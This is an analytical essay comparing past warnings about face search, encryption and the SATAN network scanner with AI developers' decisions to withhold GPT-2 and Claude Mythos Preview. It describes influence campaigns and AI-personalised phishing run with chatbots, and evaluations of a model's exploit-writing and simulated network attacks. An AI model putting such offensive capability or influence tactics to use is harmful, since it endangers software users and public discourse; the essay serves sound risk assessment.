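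Google's restraint delayed face search for a time. Face recognition improved, the photographs were on public websites, and in 2017 a start-up that became Clearview AI began collecting them. Kashmir Hill exposed the company in January 2020 in her New York Times article *The Secretive Company That Might End Privacy as We Know It*. Clearview had copied more than three billion images from Facebook, YouTube and millions of other sites without asking the people in them. The company said that more than 600 law enforcement agencies had started using its service in the previous year. An officer could upload a picture of a stranger and get back other photographs of the same person, with links to the pages they came from.

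PimEyes, a search engine that began in Poland, offers much the same thing to the public for a monthly fee. The company says people should search only for their own faces, but it does little to stop them searching for someone else's. In 2024 two Harvard students connected it to camera glasses and showed that they could identify strangers on the street and look up their home addresses within a minute or two. The students did not release the software.

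The clearest case of these products harming an individual is that of Randal Quran Reid. In November 2022, police in Georgia arrested him on warrants from Louisiana, where a thief had used a stolen credit card to buy designer handbags. Reid said he had never been to Louisiana. He spent most of a week in jail before the police dropped the case. The New York Times later reported that the Louisiana sheriff's office had relied on a match from Clearview.

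In January 2025 the Washington Post counted at least eight Americans whom police had wrongly arrested after a face recognition match. Several of those matches came from police or licensing databases, which Google's warning was not about. For example, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 because software had matched a blurred image of a shoplifter to his driving-licence photograph. That could have happened even if nobody had ever copied a photograph from Facebook. Reid's arrest, however, is a harm that web-wide face search added, because he lived several hundred miles away and a search limited to Louisiana's own mugshots probably would not have found him.

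Better matching would not remove the whole problem, because Google seems to have been worried about correct identification by the wrong person. Stalkers, abusive former partners and governments that want to know who attended a protest all benefit from an accurate tool. Evidence of this harm is thinner, partly because people identified by strangers through PimEyes usually never find out. Campaigners from Big Brother Watch complained to the British privacy regulator in 2022 that the site could enable stalking, but their complaint does not show how many people have been stalked this way.

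Regulators have treated the loss of privacy itself as a harm. The Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview €30.5 million in 2024 for building an illegal database, after fines in France, Italy and Greece. In the United States, Clearview agreed in 2022 to stop selling access to its database to most private companies. Investigators have also used the software to identify abused children. Schmidt gave no number or date, so we can't judge whether he was right about the scale of the harm. But he was right to expect harm, and it began within a few years of the product reaching customers, so the fears about search engines were not all false alarms.

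### The search engine as a yardstick

Search engines now play a second role in arguments about AI. When someone warns that a chatbot will explain something dangerous, the usual reply is that you could already find it online. That reply is sensible if the chatbot only repeats what a search would have turned up, because withholding the chatbot then protects nobody.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues turned this reply into a method in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They were writing about open models, whose developers publish the model weights, the file of numbers that lets anyone with a copy run the model. Opponents of open release had listed the harms that such models might cause. Kapoor and colleagues replied that the relevant quantity was the marginal risk:

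marginal risk = risk with the model − risk with existing tools

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" sets out six steps for anyone who warns of a misuse. They should first say what the threat is, how large it already is without open models, and what defences exist. They should then show that the model adds to the threat, explain how hard the addition would be to defend against, and state what the analysis assumes. The paper applies these steps to earlier studies and finds that most skipped some of them. In biosecurity, for example, researchers had shown that a model would give out worrying information but had not checked what someone could find online.

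The risk in this subtraction depends on several quantities, including how many people attempt a crime and how many of them succeed. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people a year attempt some crime with the help of a search engine and 1 per cent succeed, resulting in 10 crimes. If a chatbot raises the success rate to 1.2 per cent, there will be 12 crimes, and the marginal risk is 2 crimes a year. But if the chatbot also makes the crime look easy enough to attract another 1,000 people, there will be 24 crimes, and the marginal risk is 14. An experiment that compares success rates among recruited volunteers would measure the change from 1 to 1.2 per cent but miss the 12 crimes committed by the additional people.

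The meaning of "existing tools" can also change over time. In 2024 it mostly meant search engines, textbooks and the models already on the market. If each new model may be slightly more dangerous than the last, ten releases can each pass the test while the total risk grows a great deal. Anyone who uses the test should compare against a fixed baseline, and the clearest one is the internet without any chatbot.

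### A laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published by Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues in February 2026, used that starting point for laboratory biology. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work either with the internet alone or with AI models as well. The novices then attempted practical tasks in a real laboratory, chosen because together they resemble skills that a person could misuse. This was a much better test than giving a model exam questions, since someone can have perfect instructions and still fail to carry them out in the lab.

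Only 5.2 per cent of the group with AI completed the core series of tasks, against 6.6 per cent of the group with only the internet. The groups were nearly equal in size, so this is a difference of about four people against five, too small to draw any conclusion from. The AI group did slightly better on most individual tasks, but the success rates did not differ significantly. In an analysis devised after seeing the results, the researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI modestly reducing the chance of success or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

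The trial is good evidence that chatbots of mid-2025 could not turn a beginner into a competent laboratory worker. It is weaker evidence that they didn't help at all, because so few people finished that even a large effect could have gone unnoticed. To detect a doubling of the completion rate with the usual reliability, the researchers would have needed roughly 300 people in each group, about four times as many as they had.

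The trial's null result cannot show whether later models would have an effect. The participants worked in the summer of 2025, and developers have since released several generations of much more capable systems. By October 2026, nobody appeared to have published a comparable laboratory trial with models from that year. The participants in the 2025 trial also had little experience of the work, so it cannot show what happens when the user is already skilled.

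That gap matters because of a statement made in June 2026 by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, which describes the models' abilities and the tests Anthropic ran, says that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", meaning groups with money, equipment and staff. But Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. Both are the company's assessments of its own product, and neither comes from a randomized trial.

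The statement and the trial don't contradict each other. Novices fail mostly because they lack practical skill, which a 2025 chatbot could not give them in a few weeks. A trained team already has that skill but may lack time or one specialist's knowledge, and help with either could make a big difference. The trial's result of "no significant difference" for beginners is therefore a poor reason to dismiss the warning about experts, though that warning doesn't imply that anyone with a laptop has become dangerous.

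### Finding, being guided, and handing over the work

People often need more than information, even in ordinary matters, which the reply "you could already find it online" overlooks. The full text of the tax code is free online, but most people still can't work out an unusual tax return from it. An adviser who looks at their papers, answers questions and notices mistakes gives them help that the text doesn't. An accountant who prepares and files the return helps them even more, because they no longer need to understand it.

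A search engine finds text. A chatbot can also give advice, since a user can describe what went wrong and get an answer that fits the problem. An AI agent, a program that carries out a series of steps on its own, can do the work itself if the work takes place on a computer. When a person only wants a fact, it is fair to compare AI with a search engine. When the person wants guidance, a fair comparison would measure how far users get with each tool, as the laboratory trial did. When the machine does the work, a trial of human novices measures the wrong thing, because the user's skill is no longer the obstacle. That may be the case for an attack on a computer network, but somebody still has to do laboratory work by hand.

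Clearview is the best example of how comparing a tool with what people could already do can mislead. Every photograph it copied was already online, and in 2016 a determined investigator with enough time could have found a stranger's pictures and put a name to the face. By that comparison, a face search engine would have added almost nothing. But the software made the search take so little effort that a Louisiana sheriff's office could use it in a case about a stolen credit card, and it led them to Randal Reid without anyone having to look through the photographs of several million people in other states.

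## Were encryption and security tools too dangerous to release?

Google chose to withhold its face search, but the objections to releasing encryption work and a free security program called SATAN came from government. American officials told mathematicians and programmers that publishing their work could damage national security, and in 1995 government security staff asked SATAN's two makers not to give it to the public. The work came out anyway, so we can compare the warnings with what followed.

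### The letter of 1977

In public-key encryption, each person has two mathematically linked keys, a public one that anyone can use to lock a message and a private one that unlocks it. People who have never met can therefore exchange messages securely without first agreeing on a shared secret key, which makes it practical to send a card number to an online shop.

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the idea of public-key encryption in 1976, and three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found a practical method the next year. In July 1977, Joseph Meyer wrote to the IEEE, a professional body for engineers. He warned that publishing papers on encryption, or presenting them at international meetings, could break arms export law, which treated encryption as a munition. Meyer didn't mention that he worked for the National Security Agency (NSA), which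 intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own. The agency said he had acted on his own.

Nobody prosecuted the researchers, but the letter had some effect. The MIT group waited several months to send readers of *Scientific American* the copies of its paper it had promised them. At a symposium that October, Hellman presented his students' results himself, because Stanford's lawyers thought they could defend a professor more easily than a student.

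In a speech in January 1979, the NSA's new director, Bobby Inman, warned that unrestrained public discussion of codes would seriously damage the agency's ability to gather intelligence. He wanted legal power to review research before publication but settled for a voluntary arrangement, which a study group of academics and officials recommended in 1981. Researchers could send the agency their papers and were free to ignore its objections. The agency asked for changes to only a few of the papers it received.

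British government mathematicians had found the same methods by 1973 and kept them secret until 1997. Academics worked them out independently about four years after the British did, so even a strict review system in the United States might not have delayed the methods' spread for long.

### PGP, Clipper and the export rules

In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), a free program that gave anyone with a home computer strong public-key encryption. Copies soon reached other countries over the internet. In 1993 the US Customs Service began a criminal investigation into whether that amounted to exporting a munition without a licence. Export rules treated software and books differently, so MIT Press printed PGP's source code as a book in 1995. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without bringing charges or explaining why.

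In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced a compromise called the Clipper chip. It would encrypt telephone calls strongly, but two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key. Police with a court order could combine the halves and listen to the calls. Critics replied that criminals would buy other encryption products and that foreigners wouldn't want a phone if the US government held its key.

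The chip also had a technical flaw. With each call it sent a block of data that police needed to find the key, and the receiving chip checked that block with a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values. In 1994 Matt Blaze of Bell Laboratories showed that a caller could try fake blocks until the receiving chip accepted one, then make an encrypted call that police couldn't unlock. Few people outside the government bought the chip, and the administration abandoned it.

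That left the export rules, which limited most ordinary software sold abroad to 40-bit keys. Forty bits allow about a trillion keys, and each extra bit doubles the number. In January 1997 a Berkeley student found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours, using about 250 university workstations. In 1996 the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, had concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm. The government took commercial encryption off the munitions list late that year, and from January 2000 companies could sell ordinary products with keys of any length to most countries after a technical review.

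Limits on exporting strong encryption also created a security risk. In 2015, researchers discovered that many websites still accepted the weak keys these limits had made necessary, fifteen years after the limits were relaxed. An attack called FREAK could trick modern browsers into using those keys.

### Did the police lose access?

Louis Freeh, then director of the FBI, told the Senate in 1997 that encryption without a spare key for the authorities "ultimately will devastate our ability to fight crime". Since 2000, the US courts' yearly report on wiretaps has recorded how often investigators encountered encryption and whether they could get past it.

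| Year | Wiretaps authorised | Met encryption | Officials could not read the messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 1,190 | 22 | 0 |
| 2012 | 3,395 | 15 | 4 |
| 2016 | 3,168 | 125 | 101 |

For more than a decade after Freeh's warning, encryption hardly affected wiretaps. PGP was free, but most people, including criminals, found it awkward to use. That changed when companies turned on strong encryption by default, as Apple did for data stored on iPhones in 2014 and WhatsApp did for all its users' messages in 2016. Even then, only about 3 per cent of wiretaps were unreadable, though later reports listed hundreds a year.

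These figures understate the problem, because investigators have little reason to request a wiretap they expect to be unreadable. They also leave out locked phones. In 2015 someone shot Brittney Mills, who was eight months pregnant, at her door in Baton Rouge. Her family said she kept a diary on her iPhone, and detectives hoped to learn from it who she had opened the door to, but they couldn't unlock the phone. In 2024 European police chiefs jointly warned that end-to-end encryption, which prevents even the company carrying a message from reading it, would stop companies from noticing and reporting child abuse.

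Police have also exaggerated how often encryption stops them. The FBI said repeatedly that it had been unable to open nearly 7,800 phones in a single year, then admitted in 2018 that it had counted many of them more than once. *The Washington Post* reported that the true number was probably between 1,000 and 2,000. Investigators have found other ways to get evidence. In 2020, French and Dutch police broke into EncroChat, an encrypted phone network popular with criminals, and by 2023 Europol had counted more than 6,500 resulting arrests. Phones also produce location records and contact lists that detectives did not have in 1977.

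Encryption also protects shoppers. Americans spent more than $1 trillion online in 2023, which would hardly have been possible if anyone on the network could read their card numbers. This use of encryption hides little from the police, because a shop has to decrypt an order to fill it and a court can demand the shop's records. Police lose access mainly when only the two people in a conversation hold the keys. But the same mathematics protects both orders and private conversations, so a rule against publishing it would have held back both.

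Private conversations also have benefits, though people disagree about some of them. Edward Snowden used PGP in 2013 to approach the journalists who published his leaks about the NSA. In late 2024, after Chinese hackers had broken into American telephone companies and reached systems used for court-ordered wiretaps, US officials advised people to use encrypted messaging. The breach was a practical argument against building police access into encryption, as police had wanted since Clipper, because intruders can use that access too.

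### SATAN and the automatic rifles

Dan Farmer, who ran network security at the computer maker Silicon Graphics, and Wietse Venema of Eindhoven University of Technology created SATAN (Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks). It scanned a computer or a whole network to find which services each machine offered, checked for about ten well-known weaknesses, and explained how to fix the ones it found. It did not break into the machines. *Satan-where to find it* (Dietz, 1995) passed on to other administrators a message in which Venema said that he and Farmer had more intrusive tools but did not intend to give them away.

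They planned a staged release, in which the program would reach more people at each step:

- 24 February 1995: a test version for selected experts
- 15 March: a second test version for selected major sites, and the documentation for everyone
- 5 April: the program itself, free to anyone

Publishing the documentation three weeks early let administrators learn which holes to close, but the plan was less effective at keeping the program in trusted hands. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer World Expects Devil of a Time With Satan Program*, Farmer was helping to track the fugitive hacker Kevin Mitnick in early February when he watched an intruder, apparently Mitnick, steal an early copy.

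Mike Higgins, the Defense Department's computer security chief, was among those who asked Farmer to release SATAN only to people who would use it responsibly. Farmer refused. *Call Me Irresponsible* (Erickson, 1995) reports that Higgins compared the release to handing a gun to a 12-year-old, and that the security consultant Donn Parker compared it to giving out rocket launchers at libraries and schools. On the eve of the release, *California biker lets Satan ride out on the Internet* (Brown, 1995) quoted an industry newspaper's phrase "mailing assault rifles to 5,000 random homes". The wording and attribution of this line vary. *Protecting Networks with SATAN* (O'Reilly, 1998), an announcement for a handbook on the program, credits the Oakland Tribune and gives the wording as "automatic rifles", while *Before MYTHOS, SATAN* (Pessimists Archive, 2026) attributes the remark to Paul Cubbage,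 an analyst at the market research firm Dataquest.

Silicon Graphics came under considerable pressure to discipline Farmer and fired him shortly before SATAN's release, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Author of Satan Computer Program Fired*. Sun Microsystems hired him a month later on the condition that he not work on SATAN on company time, the newspaper reported in *Sun Hires Satan Software Designer* (1995).

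Farmer and Venema argued that intruders already had better tools. Christopher Klaus, who had written an earlier scanner called ISS, also saw nothing to argue about, since a free version of ISS had been on the internet for two years. But, as with Clearview, a tool can add to a danger by making a known trick easier. Fisher (1995), in *A Look at SATAN*, written for the Energy Department's computer security team, judged SATAN considerably more powerful than the free ISS, and SATAN had a point-and-click interface that ISS lacked. The CERT Coordination Center (1995), a government-backed team that helped sites deal with break-ins, accepted that the weaknesses were old but thought that making them easy to find raised the threat to any site that hadn't fixed them.

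Farmer also expected damage, telling the Los Angeles Times that "a great number of systems will get hammered by this thing" and that this was why he was writing it. Administrators had ignored published fixes for years, and he thought only fear would make them act. He and his critics mostly agreed that attacks were coming but disagreed about whether the repairs would justify the damage.

### What followed the release

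Four days after the release, Klaus mocked the predictions in a message headed *SATAN ATTACKS EVERYWHERE* (1995), asking whether everyone was still there. That was too soon to judge them, and he sold a competing product. But Pessimists Archive recounts that a month later Parker, who had said the internet was on the verge of being "completely wrecked", conceded to the Los Angeles Times that this hadn't happened yet. By then people had downloaded SATAN more than 10,000 times.

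CERT's yearly statistics don't show a surge either. Sites reported 1,334 incidents in 1993, 2,341 in 1994 and 2,412 in 1995. Reports rose 75 per cent in the year before SATAN appeared and 3 per cent in the year it appeared, while the internet kept growing. Some of the slowdown came from changes in reporting and counting. CERT explained that sites now handled more incidents themselves or reported them to other teams, and that its staff had become better at recognising when several reports were part of one large incident.

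In *Security Incidents on the Internet* (1998), John Howard of Sandia National Laboratories found mentions of scanners in 2.6 per cent of 4,299 incidents, or about 110, from CERT's records for 1989 to 1995. The real share was probably higher, because only 18 per cent of the records named any tool. Still, the records could have missed a disaster caused by SATAN only if its use had gone almost entirely undetected.

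In December 1995, CERT's *Widespread Attacks on Internet Sites* (1995) reported the closest thing to the predicted harm. Intruders had attacked hundreds of sites and taken full control of many of them. They used automated tools to scan for weaknesses in NFS, a file-sharing system, and NIS, a password system, both of which SATAN checked. CERT did not say which scanner they used, and other scanners could have found the same weaknesses. The two flaws that gave the intruders full control were not on CERT's list of those that SATAN looked for. SATAN may still have played some part, since an easy-to-use scanner would have helped with this kind of attack.

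By August 1996 CERT's own form for reporting a break-in asked victims whether they had been running SATAN as one of their security tools.

### Do defenders gain more than attackers?

People who favour open release often argue that defenders gain more than attackers from the same tool, because skilled attackers already have something similar and many defenders don't. Defenders can also fix a hole permanently, after which the tool is no use against them. As Fisher put it, a system's safety depended on who used SATAN first.

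Some simple arithmetic shows how much fixing this requires:

break-ins = sites attacked × share of those sites with an open hole

Suppose intruders attack 100 sites a year and 60 per cent have an open hole, so 60 break-ins follow. If a free scanner makes attacking easier and intruders now attack 200 sites, break-ins stay at 60 only if the share with an open hole falls to 30 per cent, which means half of the vulnerable sites would have to make repairs. In practice, more than half would have to, because intruders can also use the scanner to see which sites to skip.

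*Shall We Dust Moscow?* (Farmer, 1996) provides the best available evidence on the repairs. In late 1996, Farmer ran SATAN, with some extra tests, on about 2,200 computers, without breaking into any. He chose mostly prominent websites and added a random group for comparison. He classed a site as "red" if an intruder could get in with a few simple commands, and "yellow" if the weakness was less direct or he couldn't confirm it without intruding. The percentages come from his *Conclusions and Recommendations*.

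| Type of site | Computers | Red | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | 660 | 36% | 33% |
| Credit unions | 274 | 20% | 31% |
| US federal sites | 47 | 38% | 23% |
| Newspapers | 312 | 39% | 31% |
| Sex sites | 451 | 26% | 41% |
| All prominent sites | 1,734 | 31% | 34% |
| Random group | 469 | 17% | 16% |

Nearly two-thirds of the prominent sites had a weakness, about twice the share in the random group. Farmer called his figures upper limits, since some of the yellow problems might have been harmless. Garfinkel (1996), in *SATAN uncovers high risk of Web attack*, reported that Venema, who reviewed the data, thought the results were probably on the low side because SATAN recognised only widely known problems. Defenders also weren't watching closely. The scans could easily have passed for an attack, and free programs could detect them, but Farmer received only three e-mails about the survey,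 according to *Testing methodology*, his account of how he ran it.

Nobody ran the same survey before SATAN's release, so we can't tell whether the share of vulnerable sites had fallen. Many of these organisations had only just come onto the web, and their administrators may have missed the alarm of April 1995. But the survey is hard to reconcile with Farmer's forecast that administrators would be "racing to fix their systems". It also makes the prevention paradox an unlikely explanation for the quiet that followed the release. If so many sites were still vulnerable twenty months after a free tool for finding the weaknesses came out, something other than repairs must have been holding intruders back.

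Farmer's explanation was that intruders had little to gain. In 1996 a bank's website was mainly an advertisement, so nobody could steal money through it, and he described intruders as "generally benign". He feared that this would change once money moved online. If he was right, the quiet of 1995 is weak evidence of what the same scanner would do on a network that carried payments.

The argument that releasing a tool helps defenders is also weaker when the tool reveals unpublished flaws. SATAN looked only for known flaws, most of which had fixes. Klaus thought the alarm about SATAN was overblown, but he still refused to post code for exploiting new bugs. He sold the later version of ISS with each copy restricted to particular networks, and said he had not heard of any intruder using it.

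### How the two warnings score

Freeh named a harm and a plausible cause when he warned that police would lose access, but he gave no date, and "devastate" can't be measured. The government did act on the warning, but encryption defeated hardly any wiretaps in the decade after export controls were relaxed, which is evidence against the idea that the controls had preserved police access in the 1990s. The harm came slowly, once companies made encryption automatic. It is real in a case like Brittney Mills's, but Freeh greatly overestimated it, and the gains in commerce and privacy have been much larger than any harm recorded in the wiretap reports. Whether the NSA's version of the warning was right is unresolved, because most of the evidence is secret. Documents from Snowden suggest that the agency was spending about $250 million a year to get around commercial encryption, so wider use of encryption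 had at least made its work more expensive.

SATAN did far less harm than critics predicted. Their warning was unusually easy to test because they named a particular program and expected trouble at once. The comparisons to rifles and rocket launchers went well beyond the evidence, so the episode was a technology panic. CERT's more careful statement, that the program raised the threat to sites that hadn't fixed known weaknesses, was reasonable and may have been true. In *Interview with Dan Farmer* (Farrow, 2014), Farmer said that "the Internet survived" and that the release hadn't been quite like mailing out rifles. He was right, but his survey suggests that he had also overestimated how many people would fix their systems.

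## What happened when AI companies withheld their own models?

Officials and outside experts raised the alarm about SATAN, while the program's makers wanted to release it. With AI models, the developer has often been the one to warn that its product could do harm and hold it back, while outsiders accuse it of exaggerating. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019, and Anthropic did it with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. Enough time has passed to judge OpenAI's warning fairly well, but Anthropic's can be judged only in part.

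### What OpenAI wrote about GPT-2

GPT-2 was a language model, a program that continues text by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from the web, and the largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. OpenAI announced the model on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications* and said it would publish only a much smaller version because of "concerns about malicious applications". The misuses it named were misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked posts on social media, and spam and phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money).

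The next day, *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (Cockburn, 2019) gave readers of The Independent a blunter version of OpenAI's announcement. People still quote "too dangerous to release" as OpenAI's own words, but the phrase doesn't appear in the announcement. OpenAI called its decision "an experiment", said it wasn't sure the decision was right, and expected that some other researchers could reproduce the model. It also reported that GPT-2 wrote reasonable samples about half the time on familiar topics such as Brexit, did worse on technical ones, and sometimes described fires burning under water. The company worried mainly that GPT-2 and the wider trend it belonged to were making fake text cheaper to produce.

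Jeremy Howard's *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) reported that academics in the field reacted mostly negatively, saying that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI had withheld it only to attract media attention. In posts collected by Packt Hub, Anima Anandkumar accused OpenAI of spreading fear and obstructing science, since nobody can check a result without the model, and Mark Riedl said that withholding GPT-2 made it look more important than it was and let the company "talk about saving the world". Others defended the decision, including The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, which addressed the comparison with Photoshop by arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

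### Nine months of staged release

After first refusing to release the full GPT-2 model, OpenAI began a staged release in May 2019, publishing a larger version at each step. Meanwhile, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University measured how credible people found text from three of the four versions.

| Release | Parameters | Credibility score, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | 124 million | not reported |
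| May 2019 | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August 2019 | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November 2019 | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's main report on the release, describes two studies of how credible readers found GPT-2's writing. In the first, Kreps and McCain had GPT-2 continue a real New York Times article and picked the three or four most readable results out of every twenty. OpenAI reported that 72 per cent of one group of readers judged such articles credible, against 83 per cent for real ones. This showed what a patient propagandist could do, but a spammer wants text that needs no editing, so the second study used an automatic filter instead of a person. In that study, the full model's credibility score was 0.19 points higher than the next largest model's, while the previous increase in size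 had added 0.65 points. OpenAI gave the small last gain as a reason to publish the full model. According to the report, readers often noticed mistakes but explained them away because the story sounded plausible.

OpenAI also built a detector, which was right about 95 per cent of the time on a test set split evenly between human writing and text from the largest model. Its alarms would be less reliable where machine-written text is rarer. If a website received a million posts a day, 1 per cent of them machine-written, a detector that was right 95 per cent of the time on both kinds would catch 9,500 of the 10,000 machine-written posts but also flag 49,500 posts by real people. More than four in five of its alarms would be false. OpenAI thought a working system would need to be at least 99.9 per cent accurate, and it expected detection to get harder as models improved.

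To look for misuse, OpenAI monitored public forums where people had previously organised disinformation and harassment. Solaiman and colleagues found talk of misusing GPT-2 but hardly any definite plans, and no sign that the people talking had the skill to carry them out. They thought press coverage had prompted much of this talk, which had declined by mid-May, so the alarm may have spread the idea. They noted that they could not see what states or sophisticated criminals were doing. OpenAI's partner, the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism, trained GPT-2 further on the writings of four extremist movements and got usable propaganda from it.

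Max Weiss, a Harvard student, gave a stronger demonstration in December 2019, when he used GPT-2 to write about a thousand comments on a proposed change to Medicaid in Idaho. He submitted them to the government's website, where they made up more than half of all the comments, then told officials what he had done and withdrew them. People he surveyed could not tell them from human comments. Weiss did this as research, and nobody has documented large-scale malicious use of GPT-2.

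GPT-2 is easier to judge than the Y2K bug because OpenAI ended its precaution by publishing the full model unchanged. The delay therefore can't explain why so little happened afterwards. It also may not have kept the technology from others for long. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had reproduced the model, and Nvidia had trained one more than five times as large. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Vanya Cohen, who had helped build a copy at Brown University, said that withholding the original slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed copying, since such models were then the best tools for detecting their own output. Solaiman and colleagues disagreed in part, because a detector that does well on today's text can still miss text from someone who has adjusted the model to evade it, and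 releasing the model helps that person too.

### Did the harms arrive later?

People who cite GPT-2 as a false alarm usually consider only what happened up to November 2019. Much stronger models have since reached hundreds of millions of people, and all four harms that OpenAI named have occurred.

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, had found 49 websites of mostly AI-written news by May 2023 and more than 1,200 two years later. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) describes several covert influence campaigns that used ChatGPT. One, probably run from China, generated social media posts and then replies to them, so that the posts would look popular. Anthropic reported in April 2025 that a commercial operation had used its model Claude to run more than 100 fake political personas. The operation used Claude to write the personas' posts and to decide when each account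 should like, share or comment. In a controlled experiment on phishing, Heiding and colleagues (2024) sent e-mails to 101 volunteers. The click rate was 12 per cent for ordinary scam messages and 54 per cent both for messages personalised by AI and for messages written by human experts.

That last figure matters most for marginal risk, because AI was no more persuasive than an expert con artist but could write to thousands of people at very little cost. OpenAI similarly wrote in October 2025 that the attackers it had caught were using AI to speed up old methods and had not gained new abilities from its models. Most of the influence campaigns attracted few real readers. In February 2026, the company described a user connected with Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user's later requests suggested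 that the campaign had gone ahead with other tools.

These reports count only the misuse that a company detects on its own service, and companies have reasons to publicise their successes. A company can't see what people do with open models on their own computers, so the true amount of misuse is probably larger than reported. The four harms are real, but nobody has a good estimate of their total size.

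OpenAI was therefore wrong about GPT-2, or at least far too cautious, but right about later models. It deserves less credit for being right about those than it might seem, because it didn't say when the harms would come or how large they would be. Still, it named four specific harmful uses and explained how cheaper text would lead to them, which is more than most critics of SATAN did. The episode also shows a limit of withholding models. Keeping GPT-2 back for nine months could not have prevented the harms, because they came from models that many companies built later.

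### Claude Mythos Preview

For several years after GPT-2, companies mostly stopped withholding models and released them with safeguards, such as training them to refuse dangerous requests. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* traces this change through Jack Clark, who defended GPT-2's staged release as OpenAI's policy director and later co-founded Anthropic. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not put Claude Mythos Preview on general sale.

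Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) claimed that it had found thousands of serious zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years, and it let an attacker crash any machine running the system by connecting to it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

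After finding a flaw, an attacker still has to write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to do damage. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned a set of known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

Outsiders could check some of this. Developers confirmed and repaired the flaws that Anthropic described in detail. For many unrepaired flaws, the company published a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a document. Nobody can reconstruct the document from the code, but once Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that the company already had it in April. OpenAI offered nothing comparable in 2019, when its main evidence of future harm was that the samples read well.

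Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to eleven partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. They could use it only for defence. The company promised up to $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Anthropic wanted defenders to find and repair the worst flaws before anyone else had a similar tool, and thought that it "will not be long" before others did.

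*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports an independent test of the model and calls it "a step up" over earlier ones. In the hardest part, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Mythos Preview completed every step in 3 of 10 attempts. In May the institute tested a newer version, which succeeded in 6 of 10. With so few attempts, the improvement could be luck, because two equally good models that each succeed about half the time would differ by at least that much in about a quarter of such comparisons. The newer version also completed a second simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, which is better evidence of progress because no model had completed it before.

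By then, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts, the same score as Mythos Preview in April. Anthropic's forecast that such abilities would spread quickly had proved right within weeks, which left its partners little time. But the test does not show that either model could take over a real company's network. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* points out that the simulated network had no active defences, so nobody was watching for intruders or trying to remove them.

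### Is the warning a form of marketing?

On 9 June, about two months after the announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 came with safeguards to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or getting sensitive biological information. Anthropic gave a version with fewer restrictions, Claude Mythos 5, to a small group of defenders.

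Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the industry, thought this exposed a routine of "scare, hype, release". In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, he wrote that the same people had followed it for seven years, since Clark and Anthropic's founders Dario and Daniela Amodei had all worked on the GPT-2 announcement. He noted that Anthropic's valuation had jumped after the scare, and that the world had not ended. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained of "fear-based marketing" around restricted models, according to Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance between AI safety narratives*. He was talking about a competitor, but by September OpenAI was also restricting a model.

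The charge is plausible as an account of motive. A company that calls its product dangerously powerful also tells customers that it is powerful. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview states in a footnote that the company's own rules did not require it to withhold the model, and rates the overall risk of catastrophe as low. But a company can profit from a warning that is true. Farmer chose SATAN's name to attract attention, but the weaknesses the program listed were real.

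Marcus gets the sequence wrong. In April Anthropic had already written that it wanted to offer models of this class widely once it had better safeguards, and that it would try these out on a weaker model first. Releasing a restricted version in June was consistent with that plan, though it is fair to ask whether two months was long enough to make the safeguards reliable. The quiet after June can't settle the argument either, because the safeguards meant that the public never got the model Anthropic had warned about.

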